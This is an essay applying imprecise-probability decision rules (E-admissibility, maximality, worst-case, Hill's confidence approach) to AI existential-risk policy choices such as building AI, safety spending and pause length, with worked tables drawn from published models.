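Suppose a catastrophe would be a loss of 100, in whatever units the forecaster uses to compare gains and losses. A safeguard would halve the catastrophe's probability, P(D), but bring a fixed loss L of its own. The expected value of an act is the average of its possible results, weighted by their probabilities. It is −100 × P(D) without the safeguard and −50 × P(D) − L with it, so the safeguard is worth adopting whenever 50 × P(D) exceeds L.

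| Price | Break-even P(D) | Expected value with the safeguard | Expected value without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.01 | −4.5 to −1.5 | −8 to −2 |
| 3 | 0.06 | −7 to −4 | −8 to −2 |
| 5 | 0.10 | −9 to −6 | −8 to −2 |

At a price of 0.5, the safeguard is worth buying under every distribution in the forecaster's set, and at 5 it is worth buying under none. The conflict between the forecaster's original numbers therefore doesn't affect either decision. It does affect the decision at any price between 1 and 4, such as 3, because the break-even point then lies inside the range.

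The forecaster has to compare the two acts at the same value of P(D). In the table, the ranges of expected value with and without the safeguard overlap at all three prices, even where one act is better at every value of P(D) in the range. A rule called interval dominance rejects an act only if its highest expected value is below the lowest expected value of some other act. Under this rule, the forecaster could refuse a safeguard that cost almost nothing. Troffaes (2007), in *Decision Making under Uncertainty Using Imprecise Probabilities*, suggests that interval dominance leaves too many options open but is useful as a quick first filter, because it never removes an act that the stricter rules would keep.

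### Rules that can leave the choice open

Isaac Levi's rule, E-admissibility, permits an act if at least one distribution in the set gives it the highest expected value, including ties. Peter Walley's rule, maximality, permits an act unless some other act has a higher expected value under every distribution. At a price of 3, both rules permit the forecaster to buy the safeguard or to do nothing, since doing nothing is better if P(D) is 0.02 and buying is better if it is 0.08. The rules always agree when there are only two acts.

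With three acts, they can lead to different choices. Suppose the forecaster can also hedge by taking a weaker measure, which brings a sure loss of 1.4 and cuts the probability of catastrophe by a fifth. Its expected value is −1.4 − 80 × P(D).

| P(D) | Do nothing | Hedge | Safeguard at 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | −2 | −3 | −4 |
| 0.05 | −5 | −5.4 | −5.5 |
| 0.06 | −6 | −6.2 | −6 |
| 0.08 | −8 | −7.8 | −7 |

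The hedge beats doing nothing only if P(D) is above 0.07, and it beats the safeguard only if P(D) is below about 0.053, so it is never the best of the three acts. E-admissibility therefore excludes it. Maximality permits it, because neither of the other acts beats it throughout the range.

E-admissibility gives the better answer here. Suppose the forecaster buys the safeguard with probability 0.4 and otherwise does nothing. This lottery has an expected value of −1.2 − 80 × P(D), which is 0.2 better than the hedge whatever P(D) is. Troffaes makes the same argument with a different example, and notes that the two rules give the same answer once people can choose any such lottery. A forecaster who could buy 40% of the safeguard for 40% of the price, and get 40% of the benefit, wouldn't need the lottery.

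However, E-admissibility is sensitive to whether the set includes the middle of the range. If the hedge cost 1 instead of 1.4, it would be the best act for any P(D) between 0.05 and about 0.067. E-admissibility would then permit the hedge for a forecaster who reports "0.02 to 0.08" but not for one who reports "0.02 or 0.08", because the hedge is second best at both values. Maximality would permit it in both cases. An act that is a close second whatever happens is often worth choosing, so this is another argument for including the middle.

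The philosopher Jon Williamson objects that rules like these lead to paralysis. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that one reason for using sets of probabilities was to represent options that a person can't rank. In practice the forecaster can't avoid choosing, because not buying the safeguard is one of the options. The greater danger is that when a rule permits both acts, the forecaster will end up with whichever happens by default. In *Scientific Uncertainty and Decision Making*, Seamus Bradley accepts that under severe uncertainty rationality may only rule out some options. His main example is climate policy, where he warns that looking for the optimal act on weak evidence can lead to poor decisions.

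### Rules that always give an answer

The worst-case rule, also known as Gamma-maximin, ranks acts by their lowest expected values. At a price of 3, these are −7 with the safeguard and −8 without it, so the forecaster buys it. The best-case rule, Gamma-maximax, ranks acts by their highest expected values. These are −4 with the safeguard and −2 without it, so the forecaster doesn't buy it. The Hurwicz rule takes a weighted average of the worst and best cases. With equal weights, the averages are −5.5 with the safeguard and −5 without it, so the forecaster doesn't buy it. They would buy it only if the worst case had more than two-thirds of the weight. Evidence about AI can't determine what the weight should be.

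In this example, each rule amounts to choosing a value for P(D), because every act does worst when P(D) is highest. The worst-case rule uses 0.08, the best-case rule uses 0.02, and the equal mix uses 0.05.

The worst-case rule depends heavily on the upper end of the range. The forecaster would pay up to 4 for the safeguard under this rule. If they had given no estimate for other routes to catastrophe, the upper end would be 0.76, and they would pay up to 38 for a safeguard that halved the risk from every route.

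The worst-case rule can also pick an act that isn't best under any distribution in the range. In an example from Troffaes, a coin's probability of landing heads is between 28% and 70%. One available bet pays 2.35 for certain, and another pays 3 on heads and 2 on tails. The worst-case rule picks the certain 2.35, because the second bet's expected payoff could be as low as 2.28. But for every probability of heads in the range, at least one other bet has an expected payoff above 2.35.

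Levi avoids this by having a person first keep only the E-admissible acts, then choose among them with a secondary test. *Distinguishing indeterminate belief from "risk-averse" preferences* (Steele 2007) discusses Levi's view that this secondary test concerns risk or security rather than belief. The certain 2.35 fails the first test. If the secondary test compares worst expected values, the person then takes the bet that pays 3 or 2, and the forecaster in the safeguard example buys the safeguard.

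| Rule | Choice when the safeguard costs 3 | Most the forecaster would pay for the safeguard, without the hedge | What the rule assumes beyond the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| E-admissibility | Safeguard or nothing | Left open between 1 and 4 | Nothing |
| Maximality | Safeguard, hedge or nothing | Left open between 1 and 4 | Nothing |
| Worst-case | Safeguard | 4 | Only the lowest expected value matters |
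| Best-case | Nothing | 1 | Only the highest expected value matters |
| Hurwicz, equal weights | Nothing | 2.5 | The highest and lowest matter equally |
| E-admissibility, then worst-case | Safeguard | 4 | The lowest expected value decides between permitted acts |

The assumptions in the last four rows are about how much caution is appropriate, not about AI. Two people with the same range can disagree about them even if neither has misread the evidence.

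### Elga's two bets

In *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (2010), Adam Elga objects that there is no satisfactory rule for acting on a range of probabilities. He describes two bets on a single claim. Here the claim, T, is that transformative AI arrives by the date in question, and the forecaster gives T a probability between 0.2 and 0.8.

- Bet A loses $10 if T is true and wins $15 if it is false.
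- Bet B wins $15 if T is true and loses $10 if it is false.

Someone offers the forecaster bet A, then immediately offers bet B. The forecaster knows in advance that both offers are coming, learns nothing about T in between, and cares only about money. Accepting both bets guarantees a gain of $5. A person with an exact probability for T would accept A if that probability was below 0.6 and B if it was above 0.4, so they would always accept at least one. For the forecaster, the expected value of each bet ranges from −$5 to $10. If they consider the bets one at a time, E-admissibility and maximality let them refuse both and miss the guaranteed $5.

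A forecaster with a P(D) of 0.02 to 0.08 may refuse to sell, for 6 cents, a ticket that pays one dollar if catastrophe occurs, and also refuse to buy the same ticket for 4 cents, even though doing both would earn 2 cents for certain. Elga thinks that no perfectly rational person could refuse both, and that a similar pair of bets exists for any range.

Levi accepts that a rational person may refuse both bets, because nothing obliges them to use the same distribution for two separate decisions. Elga admits to having no further argument against this and asks readers to imagine the case vividly. Levi's answer is awkward for this forecaster, who adopted a range because the original four numbers guaranteed a loss. Someone who revised their numbers for that reason has at least a reason to examine a rule that lets them miss a guaranteed gain.

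The forecaster could avoid the problem by always using the midpoint of the range to value bets. Elga replies that this defeats the purpose of having a range. With a range of 10% to 80%, a ticket that pays $100 if the event happens would have to be worth exactly $45 to the forecaster. If the evidence can support a price that exact, it is hard to see why it can't support an exact probability.

In *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (2012), Elga adds the philosopher Sarah Moss's point that people who follow the midpoint rule don't always bet like people with exact probabilities. In the running example, the midpoints of the forecaster's set are 0.5 for transformative AI, 0.2 for misaligned transformative AI and 0.42 for aligned transformative AI. The last two should add up to the first, but they add up to 0.62, so the midpoint rule would make the forecaster incoherent again.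 An opponent could sell the forecaster separate tickets on misaligned and aligned transformative AI for 62 cents in total, buy back a ticket on transformative AI for 50 cents, and keep 12 cents whatever happened.

### Replies to Elga

One reply is that refusing the first bet restricts what the forecaster may do about the second. In one version, refusing bet A narrows the forecaster's range for T to between 0.6 and 0.8, which makes bet B attractive. Elga objects that this changes a belief without new evidence. By the same reasoning, someone unsure about the weather who put on a rain poncho would have to become more confident of rain.

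In another version, the forecaster's beliefs don't change, but when they refuse A they plan to accept B and then keep to that plan. Elga replies with the case of Sally, who cares only about money. In one situation she has already refused A and is now considering B, and in another she is offered B alone. Her beliefs about the claim and the consequences of accepting or refusing B are the same in both, so Elga thinks she can't be rationally required to act differently in them. If she doesn't mind breaking plans, having made one gives her no reason to accept B.

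A person could instead assess the two choices together, as a single plan. Refusing both bets is then $5 worse than accepting both under every distribution, so E-admissibility and maximality both exclude it, even though they permit each refusal by itself. Elga uses the Sally example against this too, because refusing B would complete an irrational sequence in one situation but not in the other. Refusing B does have the same future consequences in both situations, but Sally's conduct as a whole differs, and a judgment of the whole can reasonably take the earlier refusal into account. The plan is also easier to defend if she can commit to it before the first bet, for instance by signing a contract.

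Chandler's *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp* shows that someone who follows the worst-case rule doesn't need to commit if they look ahead. Suppose the forecaster has accepted A. Accepting B as well guarantees $5, while refusing it could leave them with an expected loss of $5, so they will accept B. If they have refused A, they will also refuse B, because its worst expected value is −$5, and end up with nothing. A forecaster who looks ahead therefore compares a certain $5 with nothing and accepts A.

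Chandler proves that this works for any range, provided the forecaster is certain they will remember the first choice, keep the same beliefs and follow the same rule for the second bet. Elga concedes in the errata that the worst-case rule escapes the argument. E-admissibility and maximality do not escape in this way, because a forecaster who follows either rule may refuse both bets even when looking ahead.

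*A Decision Theory for Imprecise Probabilities* (Rinard 2015) extends the comparison between ranges and vague words to decisions. An act is determinately permissible if every distribution in the set permits it, and determinately impermissible if none does. If some permit it and others don't, it is indeterminate whether the act is permissible, meaning that there is no fact about whether it is. Refusing both bets is wrong under every one of the forecaster's distributions, so it is determinately impermissible. For each bet considered alone, it is indeterminate whether refusing it is permissible. This gives the right answer about the pair, but it doesn't help the forecaster decide whether to buy a safeguard priced at 3, because it is indeterminate whether they may buy it and also whether they may do without it.

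This approach may also rule out some choices that ranges were supposed to allow. Suppose an urn holds 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people prefer a bet on red to a bet on blue, but prefer a bet on "not red" to a bet on "not blue", a pattern made famous by the economist Daniel Ellsberg. No single distribution supports both preferences, since one requires red to be more probable than blue and the other requires the reverse. The worst-case rule supports both, because the chance of red is known to be one-third while the chance of blue could be anything from zero to two-thirds. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bradley has argued that a version of this case is a problem for Rinard's theory and two others. Requiring one distribution to support all of a person's choices prevents them from refusing both of Elga's bets, but it also forbids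 Ellsberg's pattern.

Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, think Elga asks too much of rational sequences of choices, and defend rules that merely permit refusing both bets. They also point out that a similar argument would show that any two goods can be ranked, which seems too strong. Someone who can't rank a career in music against one in law can also make a series of individually reasonable choices and end up worse off than they needed to be. Even so, a forecaster who uses a permissive rule can resolve never to refuse a set of bets that guarantees a gain. To follow that resolution, they need to notice when the bets they are considering together guarantee a gain, but they don't need an exact probability.

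### Paying to avoid free evidence

The worst-case rule handles Elga's bets well, but it has a different problem with sequences of decisions. I. J. Good's guarantee that free evidence never makes a decision worse in expectation covers people with exact probabilities. Looking at the evidence first lets them choose the best act for each thing they might learn, rather than one act for all the possibilities.

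Bradley and Steele (2016), in *Can free evidence be bad?*, explain how this can fail for someone with a range. Ten black and ten white marbles are divided between two urns, ten to each, but you don't know how many of each colour are in either urn. A fair coin toss determines which urn a marble is drawn from. A bet on the marble wins 3 if it is black and loses 1 if it is white. The probability of black is exactly one half, so the bet has an expected value of 1 and you would take it.

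Suppose you can find out which urn the coin picked before you decide. You don't know what is in either urn, so whichever one you hear about, the probability of black would then range from 0 to 1, which is a case of dilation. The expected value of the bet would range from −1 to 3, so under the worst-case rule you would refuse it and get 0. If you foresee this, you would pay any price below 1 not to find out which urn was picked.

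The same thing can happen with the forecaster's safeguard. If there are no other routes to catastrophe and the forecaster keeps only the three repairs with an overall estimate of 0.02, P(D) is exactly 0.02 now but dilates to a range of 0.025 to 0.10 if transformative AI arrives. Suppose the safeguard costs 1.5 and the forecaster has to decide now. Buying it is worth −2.5 and not buying it is worth −2, so the forecaster doesn't buy it.

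If the forecaster could wait to learn whether transformative AI had arrived, the worst-case rule would have them buy the safeguard if it had and do without it if it hadn't. Viewed from now, that plan has an expected value of −1.3 under the repair that gives T a probability of 0.2, but −2.2 under the repairs that give it 0.8. The worst case is 0.2 below the value of deciding now, so the forecaster would give up as much as 0.2 to avoid finding out before deciding. A rule that recommends this is hard to take seriously as a guide to AI policy.

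Bradley and Steele prefer a rule that permits an act unless some other act is better under every distribution in the range, which is essentially maximality. They prove that this rule sometimes permits people to pay to avoid free evidence but never requires it, and note that earlier work shows no rule for ranges can do better. The forecaster therefore has to choose between two defects. A permissive rule may let them miss a sure gain, which they can avoid by being careful, while the worst-case rule may require them to pay to avoid evidence. The second defect seems more serious for a decision that people can revisit as evidence about AI arrives.

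### Letting the stakes decide how cautious to be

The worst-case rule uses the same range whether the decision concerns a dollar or a billion. The philosopher and economist Brian Hill thinks this is a mistake. *Confidence and decision* (Hill, 2013) gives the example of a regional governor deciding whether to allow a factory whose fumes might damage nearby maize. Experts disagree somewhat, but the governor puts the probability that the fumes reach the fields at no more than one in 100,000 and approves the factory. The next proposal is to grow genetically modified crops on the same land. The probability that their pollen reaches the fields is the same, but the possible benefits and harms are both a thousand times greater. The governor no longer feels sure enough of the estimate to rely on it.

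Hill turns the example into a pair of bets on an urn of a million red and blue balls. The governor knows that at most 10,000 are red, and advisers estimate that at most ten are. The first bet wins $10,000 if a ball drawn at random is blue and loses $1 million if it is red. If the advisers are right, its expected value is at least $9,989.90, so the governor accepts it. The second bet multiplies both amounts by a thousand, to $10 million and $1 billion. The governor now relies only on what is certain and refuses the bet, because its worst expected value is a loss of $100,000. Multiplying every amount by a thousand can't turn an expected gain into an expected loss, so no exact probability makes both choices right, and the worst-case rule with a fixed range can't explain them either.

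Hill's principle is that the more there is at stake, the more confident a person should be in a belief before relying on it. To apply it, the person needs a series of credal sets, each containing the one before. A larger set rules out fewer probabilities, so the person is more confident in any belief that holds throughout it. They also need what Hill calls a cautiousness coefficient, a function that assigns a set to each level of stakes. They then apply an ordinary decision rule, such as the worst-case rule or maximality, to the assigned set.

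The forecaster could use the best estimate of 0.028 for small decisions and the full range of repairs for larger ones. For the largest decisions, they could also include other routes to catastrophe, assuming that the probability of catastrophe given no misaligned transformative AI is at most 0.05. This gives an upper end of 0.114. The table shows the results of applying the worst-case rule to each set of probabilities. The safeguard again halves P(D), and its price is given as a percentage of the loss from a catastrophe.

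| Loss from catastrophe | P(D) used | Safeguard at 3% of the loss | Safeguard at 5% of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.028 | Decline | Decline |
| 100 | 0.02 to 0.08 | Buy | Decline |
| 10,000 | 0.02 to 0.114 | Buy | Buy |

If the forecaster uses maximality instead of the worst-case rule, the advice becomes less definite as the stakes rise. They would still decline both safeguards for a loss of 1. For a loss of 100, the cheaper safeguard would be optional, and for a loss of 10,000, both would be. *Incomplete preferences and confidence* (Hill, 2016) develops a version in which a person lacks a definite preference exactly when their confidence falls short of what the stakes require, so the forecaster gets the least definite advice about the largest catastrophes. To get definite advice at all stakes, they would need to add an assumption such as caution about the worst case.

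*Confidence in Beliefs and Rational Decision Making* (Hill 2019) argues that the main benefit is a clearer division between beliefs and values. Suppose two people are considering a bet on an urn of black and white balls in unknown proportions, and one uses a range of 0 to 1 for black while the other uses 0.25 to 0.75. With a fixed range, nobody can tell whether the second person knows more about the urn or is less cautious. In Hill's scheme, they could share the same nested sets and differ only in which one they use for a bet of that size. Experts could then supply the sets, while policymakers, who answer to the public, decide how much confidence each decision requires.

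Climate scientists already report a best estimate together with several ranges. *Confidence in Beliefs and Rational Policy Making* (Hill, 2025) cites a 2021 assessment of how much the planet would eventually warm if carbon dioxide doubled. The assessment gives a best estimate of 3°C and a likely range of 2.5 to 4°C. It also lists warming above 1.5°C as virtually certain and warming below 5°C as very likely, with high or medium confidence in each range. An AI forecaster could likewise publish a best estimate, the range across all repairs, and a wider range that allows for other routes and rough estimates.

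Hill doesn't claim to have solved the problems with sequences of choices. The confidence rule inherits them from whichever rule it applies to the chosen set, but Hill thinks any advantage exact probabilities have in such cases matters less than their failure to handle severe uncertainty. The confidence rule also raises a new question about how to count stakes. A thousand copies of the governor's small bet, all on the same ball, are equivalent to the large bet, so a governor who considered them one at a time might accept them all and end up with the gamble they had refused. The forecaster would face the same problem with a hundred small safeguards against one catastrophe, and should decide whether to count them as one decision or a hundred before calculating which choice each way of counting would favor.

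## Which AI policy choices the range settles and which it leaves open

A range of probabilities settles a choice when the break-even probability, the risk at which two options are equally good, lies outside it. Several published models imply break-even figures for choices about AI, such as whether to build it, how much to spend on safety and how long to wait. Three ranges from the earlier estimates can be compared with these figures. The superforecasters' answers on Carlsmith's six steps gave 0.2% to 1%, the AI researchers' medians gave 5% to 10%, and the running example gave 2% to 76% when the forecaster left other routes to catastrophe open.

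### Whether to build it

In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner compare two futures. In one, AI never takes over, the economy grows by 1.75% a year, and AI poses no existential risk. In the other, AI runs the economy and growth might reach 30% a year, but a misaligned AI would wipe out humanity at once. They ask how large the risk of extinction could be before a planner acting for everyone would prefer the first future.

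The answer depends mostly on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. They use a standard formula for the value of consuming C, measured in multiples of bare subsistence:

u(C) = (C^(1−θ) − 1) / (1 − θ)

The number θ is the planner's risk aversion. When θ is 1, the formula becomes the logarithm of C, so every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of value, and value has no upper limit. When θ is above 1, value never exceeds 1/(θ − 1), however rich people become. Growiec and Prettner think a θ of 1.5 is realistic.

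The table gives the highest acceptable risk when growth is 30% and the planner discounts the future by 3% a year. In the last row, today's consumption is 100 times subsistence, an illustrative figure.

| Risk aversion | Highest acceptable risk | 0.2% to 1% | 5% to 10% | 2% to 76% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | Build | Build | Open |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | Open | Don't build | Don't build |
| 2 | 0.001% | Don't build | Don't build | Don't build |
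| 1.5, consumption 100 times subsistence | 6.2% | Build | Open | Open |

The last row shows that the threshold depends heavily on how subsistence is defined. The published thresholds fit the formulas only if people today consume about 47,000 times the subsistence level, as if someone who spends $47,000 a year could barely survive on $1 a year. With θ at 1.5, people that rich already have 99.5% of the greatest possible value, so no amount of growth could justify a 1% risk of losing it. If they consume only 100 times subsistence, growth can add more value and the threshold rises to 6.2%. That falls within the researchers' range of 5% to 10%, so the range no longer settles the choice.

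There is another trap in comparing p(doom) with these thresholds. The thresholds apply to the risk once AI takes over, whereas p(doom) also counts the futures in which it never does. Growiec and Prettner calculate p(doom) from four probabilities: that transformative AI arrives (p₁), that it takes over (p₂), that it is misaligned (p₃), and that an initially aligned AI can't be corrected when its goals go wrong later (p₄). The formula is

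p(doom) = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ + p₁ × p₂ × (1 − p₃) × p₄.

They chose values for the steps to match well-known estimates of p(doom), but warn readers not to attribute those values to the people who gave the estimates. In the scenarios selected here, the risk given a takeover follows from their values for p₃ and p₄.

| Scenario | p(doom) | Risk given a takeover | p₁ | p₂ | p₃ | p₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
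| Radically Agnostic | 19% | 75% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Machines of Loving Grace | 20% | 65% | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Grok Will Know Better | 15% | 19% | 1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Nothing Ever Changes | 0.38% | 19% | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| We Just Won't Build Unfriendly AI | 0.01% | 2% | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The p(doom) in "Grok Will Know Better" is 40 times that in "Nothing Ever Changes", but the risk after a takeover (p₃) is 19% in both. A planner deciding whether to allow a takeover should therefore treat the two scenarios alike. Even in the most optimistic scenario, p₃ is 1%, which is above the 0.28% threshold.

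The superforecasters' range needs the same conversion. They gave a 72% probability that people would have both the means and strong reasons to build the kind of AI that Carlsmith describes. Dividing their range of 0.2% to 1% by that probability gives about 0.29% to 1.4%. The low end is just above 0.28%, but the margin is too small to base a decision on, because rounding one answer differently could put the low end below 0.28%.

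Growiec and Prettner also calculate how much consumption the planner would give up to make a takeover safe. Even with θ at 1, the planner would give up 87.5% of all consumption every year, forever, to remove a 10% risk of immediate extinction. For the 2% risk after a takeover in the last scenario, the planner would give up at least 10% a year. They present this as the result for an estimate as low as Yann LeCun's, but his view implies an overall risk of only 0.01%, and someone who thinks a takeover very unlikely would give up much less today.

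### How much to spend on safety

A government that can't or won't stop AI can still pay to make it safer. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, models this choice for a society that cares only about people now alive. In his model, society faces a single extinction risk after ten years and can lower it by spending before then. US agencies value a life at about $10 million, or roughly 180 years of average consumption, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's income.

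How much to spend also depends on how much it reduces the risk. In the baseline, the risk is 1%, half of it is removable, and spending one year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP each year for ten years, which cuts the risk to 0.67%. If the initial risk is 0.5%, the best share falls to 8.3%.

Jones's equation gives a break-even risk of about 0.24%, below which the best spending is zero. Above that it climbs steeply, reaching 1% of GDP at a risk of 0.26%. The risk and the removable share enter the equation only as a product, so a fivefold error in either has exactly the same effect. Solving the equation for the three ranges gives these shares of GDP:

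| Risk over the decade | If half the risk is removable | If a tenth is removable |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% to 1% | 0 to 16% | 0 |
| 5% to 10% | 33% to 40% | 16% to 23% |
| 2% to 76% | 23% to 58% | 6% to 44% |

Under these assumptions, either of the two higher ranges implies that the right amount to spend is at least 6% of GDP. *The Economics of p(doom)* cites an estimate that actual spending was about $50 million worldwide in 2020, while 1% of US GDP is more than $310 billion. The two higher ranges therefore settle whether to spend much more than now, but not exactly how much.

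The superforecasters' range doesn't settle even that. Their 1% covers the whole period to 2070. That is about 0.2% a decade if the risk is spread evenly, just below the break-even point, but they may expect most of the risk to fall in one decade.

Jones also ran the model 10 million times with randomly chosen values, including risks between 0% and 2%. The best share of GDP to spend averaged 8.1%, but in 33% of the runs it was zero. When he allowed risks of up to 10%, zero was still best in 12.8% of the runs, because no level of risk justifies spending that achieves nothing. In an interview with Gilson (2026), Jones said he couldn't name the exact figure but that it was "way bigger than anything we're spending now". His model supports that claim for most of the values he tried, but it can't show that useful ways to spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on AI safety already exist.

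### How long to wait

The philosopher Nick Bostrom reaches a very different threshold by counting lives instead of consumption. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building superintelligence with risky surgery for a fatal disease, since everyone alive will otherwise die of something. People now have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. Launching it at once raises life expectancy as long as

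(1 − risk) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any risk below 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the threshold would be 33%. All three ranges lie below 97%, but 2% to 76% crosses 33%.

The gap between 0.28% and 97% comes mostly from disagreements about what success would bring and who counts, which a better estimate of p(doom) wouldn't resolve. Growiec and Prettner count greater wealth as the benefit of AI, while Bostrom counts an end to aging. Bostrom also includes only people who already exist, so in his analysis each of them loses 40 years to extinction and there is no loss to future generations. Jones found in earlier work that fairly large risks can be worth taking if AI reduces mortality.

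Bostrom doesn't treat 97% as a recommendation. The simple comparison leaves out the option of waiting while safety research lowers the risk, which later versions of the model include. Waiting a little longer exposes people to a small chance of dying before the launch, but it makes the launch safer. The two effects balance when

risk = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + λ),

where m₀ is the yearly death rate now (1/40), m₁ is the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), and λ is the rate at which the risk falls. If the risk falls by 10% a year, λ is about 0.105 and the break-even risk is 19%. A society that starts at 20% should wait about eight months, until the risk reaches that level. A society that starts below 19% should launch at once.

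| Yearly fall in the risk | Break-even risk | 0.2% to 1% | 5% to 10% | 2% to 76% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | Launch | Launch | Open |
| 10% | 19% | Launch | Launch | Open |
| 50% | 3.4% | Launch | Wait | Open |
| 90% | 1.04% | Launch | Wait | Wait |

For a forecaster whose range is 5% to 10%, the policy choice depends only on how fast safety research progresses, because at any given rate of progress, every risk in that range leads to the same choice. The widest range often leaves the choice open even when the rate is known.

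Bostrom also considers the effects of discounting the future, a better quality of life after the launch, and people valuing each extra year of life less than the one before. If all of these apply and the risk falls by 10% a year, a society that starts at a risk of 50% or more should still launch once the risk has dropped to about 21%. The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, calls this kind of argument for acceleration "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Bostrom explicitly leaves out future generations and says that anyone seeking the best timeline overall would have to consider them. A government that cares about them at all shouldn't use these thresholds without adjusting them.

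*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* makes a better case for a short pause late in development. Bostrom expects safety to improve fastest just after the system exists, because researchers can then test the real thing. In one scenario, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for 3.6 months, then at 25% for a year. The best policy in that scenario is to launch immediately if the risk starts at 1%, wait 3.6 months if it starts at 5%, and wait 1.3 years if it starts at 20%.

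### A wait of 60 to 90 days

A similar proposal is now under debate. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the risk from AI depends on how people build and govern it, so the odds are not fixed. Amodei's plan includes a waiting period before a powerful new model can help improve its successors. Parekh (2026) reports in the newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero* that Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, and that Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait in the meantime.

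A small calculation shows what someone would need to know to judge a 90-day wait. Bostrom puts deaths from all causes at 170,000 a day, or about 15.3 million in 90 days. Suppose that advanced AI would have prevented all of them and that the wait delays it by the full 90 days. The wait then causes about as many deaths as it plausibly could, if we count only deaths that AI would otherwise prevent. Suppose also that a catastrophe would kill all 8.2 billion people alive. Nobody has measured how far the wait would lower the risk, so the table uses invented cuts of a hundredth and a tenth. The risks in the table are the two ends of the range in the running example when misaligned transformative AI is the only route to catastrophe.

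| Risk without the wait | Expected lives saved if the wait cuts the risk by a hundredth | Expected lives saved if it cuts the risk by a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.6 million | 16 million |
| 8% | 6.6 million | 66 million |

A 90-day wait that loses 15.3 million lives is worthwhile at both 2% and 8% risk if it removes a tenth of the risk. If it removes only a hundredth, it isn't worthwhile at either, so the forecaster's conflict between 2% and 8% doesn't affect the decision in either case. The forecaster would learn more from a good study of what safety researchers could do in 90 days than from settling the four original numbers.

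That depends on the assumptions. If AI would prevent only a third of deaths, the number of lives lost by waiting falls to 5.1 million. A wait that removes a hundredth of the risk is then worthwhile if the risk is 8% but not if it is 2%, so the conflict affects the decision again.

Under the costlier assumptions, the wait is worthwhile only if it lowers the probability of catastrophe by about 0.19 percentage points. With a range of 0.2% to 1%, it would have to remove 93% of the risk at the low end and 19% at the high end, which is a lot to expect from three months. With a range of 5% to 10%, removing about 4% of the risk would be enough at either end. At 76%, removing 0.25% of the risk would be enough.

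Amodei's critics mostly dispute how much the wait would achieve. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and probably an international agreement, because the US lead over China is much shorter. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) finds 14 days almost indescribably inadequate. If they are right, the first column of the table may be closer to the truth. That would count against a short wait by itself, but not against a longer one that achieved much more.

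Waiting could also raise the risk. Bostrom lists ways in which pauses can backfire, such as moving the work to less scrupulous developers, or letting computing power build up so that progress is more explosive when it resumes. Suppose the forecaster thinks waiting could do anything from cutting the risk by a tenth to raising it by a twentieth. Under maximality, which rejects an option only if another is better on every distribution in the set, both waiting and not waiting are permissible whether the risk is 2% or 8%. A higher risk increases both the possible benefit and the possible harm of waiting, so it doesn't determine which option is safer.

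### When the far future counts

The calculations so far have mostly covered people alive now or a planner who discounts the future. Many people who worry about extinction care at least as much about the generations who might live over the next thousands or millions of years. Counting those generations fully is the most serious problem for using ranges to guide action, because the range of possible long-run effects can be so wide that almost any policy is permissible.

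In *Cluelessness* (2016), the philosopher Hilary Greaves separates a harmless kind of ignorance from a troubling one. Helping a stranger cross the road slightly changes who meets whom, and therefore who is born for centuries afterwards. We have no more reason to expect this to make the world worse than better, so the possibilities cancel. Greaves calls this simple cluelessness. In complex cluelessness, there are reasons on both sides and nobody knows how to weigh them. Preventing malaria deaths, for example, changes the size of later populations, which could help or harm the people in them.

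Andreas Mogensen applies maximality to such cases in *Maximal Cluelessness* (2021). A charity that distributes mosquito nets seems to do far more good than one that grants the wishes of seriously ill children. But the nets' long-run effects may be much larger than their immediate ones, and on some reasonable probability distribution they might be bad enough in expectation to reverse the ranking. Maximality then permits giving to either charity, though Mogensen doesn't conclude that the two are equally good. He concludes that no convincing decision rule both takes our uncertainty about the far future seriously and supports the usual ranking.

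AI policy seems to have this problem at least as badly. A pause might give researchers enough time to save humanity, or it might give an authoritarian government the lead. Enforcing a pause might also require a system of control that outlasts the danger. The earlier range for the probability that a pause lowers the risk, 0.45 to 0.65, includes values above and below 0.5. Multiplying by the value of the far future makes both the possible gain and the possible loss enormous.

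The problem is less severe for a measure with a large, direct effect on extinction, because survival is itself a long-run effect. Take the safeguard from the earlier examples, which halves P(D), and suppose that D means extinction. If P(D) is 0.02, the safeguard raises the probability of survival from 0.98 to 0.99. Its side effects would have to make the survivors' future about 1% worse to cancel that gain, or about 4% worse if P(D) is 0.08. Making the future a million times more valuable doesn't change these percentages, because it multiplies the gain and the harm equally.

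The case for a weak measure is easier to overturn. If a 90-day wait removes a hundredth of a 2% risk, a side effect that made the future 0.02% worse would cancel the benefit, and it is hard to see how anyone could rule out an effect that small. Cluelessness therefore weakens the case for modest interventions with complicated political effects much more than the case for a reliable technical fix. It could still undermine both for someone who isn't confident that humanity's long-run future will be good, since survival might then be a loss.

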